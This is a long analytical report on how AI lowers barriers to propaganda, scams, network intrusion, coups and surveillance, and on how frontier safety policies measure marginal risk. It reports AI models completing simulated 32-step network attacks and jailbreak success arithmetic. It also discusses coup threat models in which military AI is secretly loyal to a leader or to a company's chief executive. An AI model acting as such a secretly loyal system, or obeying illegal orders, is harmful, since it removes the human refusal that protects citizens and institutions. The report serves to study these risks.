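The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. This is close to a natural experiment, because the people and the chatbot were the same and the main difference was whether the text appeared in an outlet with an established audience. The comparison isn't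 perfect, because articles also take more care than comments. Still, NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the same pattern across the campaigns OpenAI examined, with false stories in established media reaching more people than fake accounts did.

Writing was probably not what held the Iranians back. They published fewer than seven articles a month between July 2025 and October 2026, which one or two human writers could have managed. AI probably helped more with quality. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language read as authentic, so legitimate outlets published the articles. Awkward English had incidentally made it harder for foreign propagandists to get past editors, who control access to audiences. If AI makes credible fake journalists easier to create, it eases part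 of the constraint that Simon and colleagues thought it would not affect.

OpenAI can study only campaigns that use its models and that it manages to detect, so its reports might miss a very successful one. In the cases they describe, AI played a supporting role. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* says that the two campaigns it covers closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

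### Persuasion in conversation

AI is more likely to change minds in a conversation than in a post. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Talking with a model changed opinions by 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a short message it had written. Models became more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the claims also became less accurate. Personalising the arguments added little, as Simon and colleagues would have expected.

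The researchers paid people to take part, so these results do not refute the argument about demand. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) addressed this by treating persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had received the message. Including the cost of getting people to take part, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They also judged that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale up.

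That is a saving of a quarter to a half, whereas the cost of writing has fallen almost to nothing. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may persuade better, but an outside propagandist still has to get people to start talking. People already talk to a popular chatbot, so the scarcity of attention would offer much less protection if the company that runs it, or somebody with influence over that company, wanted to sway its users.

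### Fraud: when conversation is the main cost

A scammer needs only a few victims who lose their savings, but winning their trust can take weeks of messages. In romance-baiting scams, workers pretend to be a lover or friend before steering the victim to a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and found that 87 per cent of the labour consisted of systematic conversational tasks suited to automation.

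If AI did all of that work for free and people still did the remaining 13 per cent, the same workforce could run about 1 ÷ 0.13 = 7.7 times as many scams. This is an upper limit, since scammers also need victims with money and a way to collect it that banks won't block. In a small, week-long blinded trial, 46 per cent of people complied with a request from an AI agent, compared with 18 per cent for a human operator. The exact figures may not hold up in a larger trial, but this one found no sign that victims would be harder to fool without human operators.

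Real scammers seem to have begun with small improvements. In 2025 a criminal network apparently based in Cambodia tried to make its existing work faster and less prone to error, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who wanted messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Better writing weakens two barriers, because clumsy language had made scams expensive to run across borders and had also warned some victims.

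It is not yet clear from reported losses how large AI's effect is. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which cover most kinds of online crime, grew from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 43 per cent a year. After ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, growth slowed to about 27 per cent a year, and losses reached $16.6 billion in 2024. Something other than AI must therefore explain most of the rise, though losses might have levelled off after 2022 without AI. The figures also predate the best current models.

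Potential victims use the same tools to spot scams. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* repeats OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT flags more scams than it assists. That is encouraging, but the number of uses is a poor measure of harm. One scammer can send the same message to thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious message usually protects only themselves, and was already suspicious.

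### What limited hacking

Someone attacking a company's network usually has to find a weakness, work out how to use it, get from there to something valuable, avoid notice, and turn the result into money or secrets. The first three steps could take an expert days or weeks when the target was well defended. Poorly defended targets needed less skill, and criminals could buy ready-made tools, but somebody still had to spend time on each target.

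The evidence that AI eased this constraint used to be weak. The study of cybercrime forums described earlier found little sign that AI tools were making a significant difference. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show that the models have since improved quickly. In April 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI later found that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed an attack on a second simulated network in three of ten.

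AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The earlier test had a route that its designers had planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had none, and that its security controls were stronger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

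| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help, tested their own hypotheses and built some of their own tools. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

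Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several limits on these results. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. It was also small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended.

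Every run faced the same network with the same configuration mistake, so the 23 successes show that the models could reliably break into this network, not that they could break into 23 different ones. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, though, and often more of them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.

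Staying unnoticed may now be harder for AI attackers than getting in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and using weaknesses rose from 85 to 100 per cent, but success at evading detection only rose from 51 to 52 per cent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. No team was watching at Zero Energy, so it did little to test evasion.

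### Whether attacks have increased

British officials' statements about cyberattacks changed over the autumn of 2026. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts still had not seen exploitation of weaknesses rise in line with the number discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

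The last two statements can both be true, because some AI-assisted attacks may replace ones that the same people would have made by hand. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) partly supports this reading. The agency thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC gave no figures for the size of the rise or the losses it caused. There is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have increased, but still only weak evidence that AI has increased total damage.

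The NCSC mostly observed familiar attacks done faster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses was new and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The software was cheap to run and searched exhaustively. The agency warned that such software could now find in minutes a forgotten password or an exposed service that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

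So attackers' limited time had been protecting organisations that did not protect themselves. This was a latent constraint of the kind Surden described, and many of these organisations probably did not know they relied on it.

The cost of an attempt will probably keep falling. The Decoder reports AISI's prices for one long test run as about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models lag behind the best closed ones, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if the run fails. But an attacker who can make 70 attempts for the former price of one may not need a high success rate, especially if any of thousands of companies will do as a target.

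### How far defenders can keep up

Defenders are using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Once a weakness is fixed everywhere, no attacker can use it, however cheap attacks become. In October 2026 alone, the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses. A British government project planned as a four-week pilot found hundreds of possible problems in the government's own systems, some of them critical.

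A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and the NCSC reports that even state-linked hackers often exploit weaknesses that already have a fix. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install each fix, and attackers usually need 60 days to learn how to exploit the weakness. The company is safe from those attackers despite being slow. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the company is exposed for 25 days before it installs each fix.

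Defenders also have reasons to automate more cautiously. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, notes that an attack either works or fails, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. Defence often has no such signal, and a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, while attackers can let their software run. The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the network and can monitor and change it. Chismon is mainly concerned about the short term, when defenders can't yet rely on autonomous defence. AI attackers are also currently easy to detect because their exhaustive searching is noisy, but the NCSC warns that this may change.

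AI companies can restore some of the barrier by restricting their models. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to bypass their restrictions on cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user can try again, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. However, repeated attempts make an account look suspicious, and OpenAI applies tighter restrictions to accounts it considers risky.

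People can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so its developer has no user accounts to monitor. The developer could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which developers want to keep. Others can also train a downloaded model further and may be able to restore some of what the developer left out.

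Attackers can also switch models. The NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Propagandists switch too. A Russian operation that OpenAI had written about in 2024 was active again in 2025, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the group's attempts to make videos with other companies' tools.

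### Why cheaper hacking matters more

Part of the difference is the share of the total cost that AI removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a propaganda campaign spends 10 per cent of its budget on content and the rest on reaching people, while a hacking group spends 80 per cent on skilled labour. If AI makes the content and the labour free, and both groups spend the savings on more of the same, the propagandists can run about 1.1 times as many campaigns (1 ÷ 0.9) and the hackers 5 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.2).

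The remaining barriers also differ in how much effort they take to maintain. Readers ignore most of what they see online without trying, and will keep doing so if the amount doubles. A company has to install fixes, remove old passwords and respond to alarms, all of it faster as attackers speed up, and its barrier against hacking weakens whenever it fails to keep up. The barrier against propaganda would weaken if AI gave propagandists easy access to audiences that already trust somebody, as the Iranian articles did on a small scale.

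## Effort and staffing as limits on governments

Governments need people to fight, administer and keep watch, which has limited what rulers can do because people can refuse orders and their time is expensive. AI could weaken both limits. Refusal has sometimes decided whether a coup succeeded, and parliaments and courts depend on it more than they seem to, so losing it could greatly increase the danger. Most of the high cost of watching people has already disappeared. American courts have replaced part of the protection that this cost provided, but they took years to do so.

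### What rulers need people for

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. It considers AI systems that outperform top experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Such systems could be "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person or a small group. A leader who had them would not need to win anyone's support, and nobody could stop him by refusing to help.

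Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without a plotter. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because states cannot function without them. Competition with other countries and the search for efficiency would lead governments to replace people in one function after another, even if nobody wanted to seize power. Together, the two works describe four kinds of leverage that people could lose:

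| What a ruler needs | What people can do | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Refuse orders, or let others overthrow the ruler | Autonomous weapons and robots |
| Administration | Refuse, resign or alert the public | AI officials loyal to the leader |
| Money | Strike, or demand a say in return for taxes | Taxes on AI companies' profits |
| Law | Use discretion in applying it | AI that drafts and interprets laws |

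Kulveit and colleagues admit that the effect of this dependence is hard to recognise, because nobody has seen a state without it. The closest example is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs its citizens' taxes less. Such states tend to be less accountable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so losing one kind of dependence does not always ruin institutions that already work. Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, however, so its case is little evidence of what would happen in a state that didn't need them at all.

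Both arguments are about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress has been fast since then, but governments also have to adopt the technology, and soldiers are harder to replace with AI than clerks are.

### How many people a coup needs

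Coups have often needed very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues mention that 150 overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 did so in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In many countries, then, finding enough willing helpers was not what limited coups.

Those plotters needed the rest of the army to stay out of it. Officers have good reason not to resist a coup they think will succeed, and good reason to help defend the government if they expect their colleagues to do so. Davidson and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, write that coups often succeed by appearing inevitable. In mature democracies, soldiers expect each other to stay loyal, so coup attempts are rare.

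AI therefore threatens mature democracies especially, since military loyalty is strongest there and losing it would multiply the risk most. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to use military AI to get around that loyalty. A leader could persuade the armed forces to buy systems that put his orders above the law. The company that trains the systems could make them secretly loyal to its chief executive. A hacker could take them over, or somebody with automated factories could secretly build a new force. The first three require armies to have deployed autonomous weapons widely, though not everywhere, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past.

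### Moscow, Beijing and Seoul

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Some army generals and the commanders of the special forces that were supposed to storm the building held back, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The authorities replaced him and later sent him to prison. His army marched under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Replacing one general was easy, but in Moscow several commanders hesitated at once, and the plotters had no time to find others.

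The best recent evidence comes from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) translates the Constitutional Court ruling that describes what followed. Soldiers arrived at the National Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. Police blocked the entrances. Yoon ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had gathered to vote. Some members climbed over walls, and others never got in. The members who got inside voted to end martial law.

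According to the court, the vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". The soldiers carried out their orders slowly but did not mutiny, and the delay gave the members time to vote. The court was explaining why the plan's failure did not excuse Yoon, so it did not need to weigh one cause against another, though it had heard 16 witnesses.

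Others did what Yoon wanted. He has also been convicted of sending drones over Pyongyang that October to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the latest ruling in that case. The drones flew, perhaps because few of those involved knew their purpose. After his impeachment, presidential security forces resisted the officers who came to arrest him (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). People are more likely to refuse an order when they can see its purpose, as the soldiers at the National Assembly could.

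Refusing an order can also alert the public, which would not happen if an AI official quietly carried it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, but the next official in line obeyed. The refusals helped cause a public outcry, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned the following August.

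### Would other checks have been enough?

Refusal would matter less if parliaments, courts and protesters could stop a coup without it. Much commentary on South Korea credits them. The title of Delury's *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (2025) states one such view, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses both institutions and the collective will of the people.

These explanations are less separate from the soldiers' reluctance than they look. The Assembly could vote because soldiers did not clear the chamber. The crowd could stay because nobody fired on it. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose soldiers fully obey a president who attempts a coup 20 per cent of the time, and hold back the other 80 per cent. Parliament stops 10 per cent of attempts when the soldiers obey and 95 per cent when they hold back. The president's overall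 chance of success is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Parliament stops 78 per cent of attempts, but if machines that always obeyed replaced the soldiers, the chance of success would rise from 22 to 90 per cent. An analyst who relied on parliament's record alone could miss this. More presidents might also make an attempt, since Davidson and colleagues expect that many would act only if they saw an easy opportunity.

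Courts also depend on people to enforce their orders. A South Korean court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, and he has appealed, but he could stand trial only because police had managed to arrest him. Strikes stop putting pressure on a government if AI can do the strikers' work. Rival elites may be the most independent check if they control their own forces or AI systems. The number of people who control AI could therefore matter as much as the number it replaces.

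### Loyal guards and hired fighters

Rulers who doubted their own soldiers have long brought in others. In 2011 the monarchy in Bahrain, whose police included many recruits from abroad, put down mass protests with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. Such a ruler can already get around soldiers who refuse orders, so AI would mostly replace one obedient force with another. The added danger comes from leaders who cannot find enough loyal people today, and they are again probably those in mature democracies.

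Hired fighters have interests of their own. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for Russia in Ukraine, marched towards Moscow. Machines would not want higher pay or a share of power, but a ruler would still have to trust whoever built them, because the machines might be secretly loyal to somebody else. For a while, engineers might be able to refuse in place of soldiers. Davidson and colleagues worry that this would not last, because an AI company that automated its own research could do without most of its engineers too.

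### When watching people was expensive

AI can take over surveillance sooner than soldiers' work because surveillance requires no robots. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor law against opponents and ignore the same offences by supporters.

Staffing used to severely limit how many people a government could follow. If following one suspect around the clock takes five officers at a time, and each officer works 40 of the week's 168 hours, then each suspect needs 5 × 168 ÷ 40 = 21 officers. A force of 2,100 could follow only 100 people, even if it did nothing else, so it would have to choose them carefully whatever the law allowed.

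Surden used limits like this to challenge the view that privacy depends mainly on the law. Justice Samuel Alito made the same point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by satellite for four weeks. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for that long would once have taken a large team, which few investigations could justify, but a tracker did it at almost no cost.

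### How courts replace a lost barrier

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and its case law contains many odd distinctions, such as requiring a warrant to search a house but often not to search a car. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argues that many of these rules share an explanation. The Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules when new technology makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and to loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr compares judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a constant speed. Cars helped criminals move themselves and their goods, so the Court made cars easier to search. It tightened the rules in 2001, when it required a warrant to point a heat-sensing camera at a home.

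*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) fits the theory well. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Under older rulings, people generally lost their protection for information they gave to a company. The Court still held that police generally need a warrant for such records, partly because the records make tracking so cheap and easy. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that Kerr now calls equilibrium adjustment the Court's "adopted methodology".

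On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a few hours of records rather than the days or months covered in *Carpenter* (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in May 2019, police identified him with a geofence warrant, which requires a company to search its records for phones that were near a place at a given time. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

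*Chatrie* also shows a problem with trying to restore the old balance. No number of officers could have gone back in time to see who was near the credit union. The technology gave police a new power as well as making an old method easier, so the old balance gives little guidance on how much of that power they should have. The search also helped solve a serious crime, and the effort and staffing that surveillance once required used to prevent useful searches as well as abusive ones.

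### Slow and partial protection

The Court ruled in 1928 that tapping a telephone was not a search and did not reverse that ruling until 1967. It has become faster, but it still decided both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* about seven years after the police investigations. Carpenter himself gained little from the decision, because an appeals court upheld his convictions on the ground that the investigators had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

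Kerr thinks courts should often wait to rule until a technology and its uses have stabilised. An early ruling may be wrong and hard to reverse, as in 1928, and it may discourage legislators from writing a better rule. Justice Antonin Scalia criticised this kind of caution in a 2010 case about pager messages, calling changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

Kerr's advice that courts wait for a technology to settle worked tolerably well for the telephone, which changed slowly once it was common. It is harder to apply to AI, because courts may wait indefinitely while police practice becomes routine. An early rule can also go out of date. The 2001 ruling on heat-sensing cameras applied at least as long as the public did not generally use them. Within a decade, simple heat-sensing thermometers cost about $50, and Kerr was no longer sure that police needed a warrant to use them.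 A rule that lapses when a tool becomes cheap stops protecting people just when price no longer limits the tool's use.

Even a lasting legal rule replaces only part of the protection that was lost. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the Court in *Chatrie* left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. A warrant requires police to have a good reason for a search, but it does not make the search take more work, so it sets no limit on how many people they can watch if judges keep approving. The Fourth Amendment also does not restrict companies, stalkers or foreign states, though the effort an investigation took used to hinder them too. And it controls how police obtain records much more than how they analyse records they already hold, and AI reduces the effort that analysis takes.

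### AI that refuses

One proposal is that machines doing the work of soldiers and officials should also be able to refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. A shorter version by two of them, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), says that before giving agents any power, governments should verify that they obey the law, even when told to break it.

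A model that replaces several people may need to refuse illegal orders much more reliably than each of them did to provide the same protection. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of ten commanders, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. All ten obey only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). If ten copies of one model replace them, and the copies all decide alike and refuse 30 per cent of the time, the order succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The model would have to refuse about 97 per cent of the time to protect as well as the ten people did.

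Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent either, and the gap would be smaller. Using copies of one model also has an advantage, since a model that reliably refused would refuse in every unit at once, which no human army can guarantee. But a plotter could prepare with less risk than by sounding out a general, who may report the approach. Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI advisers could search for legal arguments that military systems would accept, and find out in advance whether those systems would obey.

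Arguments that an order is lawful may not be hard to find. South Korea's constitution permits martial law in a real emergency, and the Constitutional Court took 111 days from receiving the case to rule that there had been no such emergency when the president declared martial law in December 2024. A machine posted at the door of the National Assembly would have had minutes to decide, perhaps with false information from its commander. A narrower rule, such as never preventing legislators from meeting, would be much easier to apply than a duty to obey all of the law.

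Obeying the law is also a weaker standard than people sometimes hold themselves to. Some officials refuse cruel orders that are legal, and machines that follow the law would be no obstacle to a leader who first changes it or fills the courts with supporters. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines that combination. Prison can deter an officer but not a program, so any deterrent has to fall on the people who build the systems or give the orders. South Korea has shown that this is possible, at least when a coup fails. Yoon's former defence minister was sentenced to 23 years in the drone case alone.

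Besides legal obedience, Davidson and colleagues suggest that several independent companies should supply military AI, that weapons should have hard-wired off-switches, and that no single person should control enough of them to stage a coup. Small groups of machines could each report to a different officer, so a general would still need many people's cooperation. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. That would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse where it has mattered most, but a ban on firing would not have been enough in Seoul, where machines could have kept the members out by blocking the doors.

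All of these rules have drawbacks. Extra approvals slow an army down, and a government that fears losing a war may drop them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could also remove many of the rules on the way to seizing power. They reply that some, such as a supplier's contract terms, are hard for one side to change alone, and that even removable rules may deter a leader who would seize power only if it were easy. A court that requires a warrant seven years late can still protect the next suspect, but these rules would have to be in place before anyone attempted a coup, because a successful one may leave no independent court to correct the mistake.

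## Many small removals: the choice of baseline

AI seldom removes a barrier all at once. Each new model lowers it a little, and how dangerous a release looks depends on what the developer compares it with. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5 per cent, none looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they multiply the risk by 2.65.

### Risk compared with what?

Developers use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of how viruses spread adds almost none, because anyone could read the textbook instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety policies especially valuable where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

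It is sensible to compare a model's risk with what people could do without it, because a developer that ignored this baseline would block many harmless requests and prevent nothing. Differences are also easier to measure than totals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that catastrophes are too rare to support firm absolute estimates. A trial with novices can show whether one group does better than another even if nobody knows how many attacks to expect. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process, since the true error rate of that process is often unknown.

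The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose the yearly risk of some harm was 100 units before modern AI, and each release adds 5 per cent to the current level. After n releases, the risk is 100 × 1.05ⁿ:

| Release | Risk | Rise since the previous release | Rise since before modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |
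| 20 | 265 | 5% | 165% |

The twentieth developer can truthfully report an increase of either 165 or 5 per cent. It could also report zero if a competitor had just released an equally capable model with fewer safeguards and everyone who wanted to misuse such a model could use that one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines this choice. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

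Limiting the size of each step does not solve the problem. Under a rule that no release may add more than 5 per cent to the risk, a developer whose improvement would add 10 per cent can release half of it now and half next month. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each release two models a year, and each model adds 5 per cent to the current risk, the risk reaches 2.65 times its starting level in one year.

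A pre-AI baseline shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world, which helps in deciding how much to spend on protection, while a post-AI baseline shows what withholding this particular model would change. Measured against the pre-AI world, an exact copy of a model that anyone can download would seem to add 165 per cent to the risk, though banning the copy would prevent none of it. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing both figures. The workshop paper recommends that they at least state which baseline they use, and that they be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

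A cap on the total would limit the accumulation. If the cap were 50 per cent above the pre-AI level, the ninth release would exceed it. But the ninth developer has added no larger a share than any of the other eight, and could fairly complain if it alone had to stop.

### Which baselines companies use

Several companies define their danger thresholds against a fairly old baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

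Meta chose a different baseline in its 2025 policy, counting a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be critical, because if either were removed, the scenario could still occur with the other.

Old baselines become harder to use each year because a trial has to keep its control group away from AI, and ordinary search engines now use AI to write answers. A fixed baseline is still useful because it prevents a company from making its new model look safer by comparing it with the previous one.

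### What the policies allow when a competitor is less careful

A company can use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how well to protect it. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of that wording has since changed.

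OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most explicit clause. It lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing version to classify its Astra model.

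Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept security against theft that only matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI promises to do better than the competitor.

Anthropic's policy used to have a clause allowing it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The July 2026 version has no such clause, but that doesn't make it stricter. The old policy committed Anthropic to an acceptable absolute level of risk, with an exception for when competitors were careless. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s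 RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry recommendations used to be commitments Anthropic made on its own.

The new policy adds some checks on the use of marginal risk. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because others would pose the risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

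Anthropic has also made two promises that tighten its safeguards. If it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, where the temptation to relax safeguards would be greatest, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

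### The case for relaxing

If everyone who wants to misuse a model can get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards inconvenience honest users and prevent little or no harm. Such safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI requires when training its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar point about losing ground to competitors. This reasoning is convenient for companies that want to keep selling their models, but it could still be correct. Removing a safeguard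 that only one company maintains may change nothing because the harm is already happening elsewhere, rather than because other safeguards prevent it.

### Where the argument fails

For misuse, the argument holds only if everyone who would misuse the model would otherwise use another one. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. These conditions may not hold. Suppose 100 people would misuse a company's model if it had no safeguards, and 60 of them would otherwise use a competitor's. Dropping the safeguards raises the number of people helped from 60 to 100, an increase of two thirds. Anthropic's misuse cases included both a reseller who switched models and a researcher who settled for weaker help.

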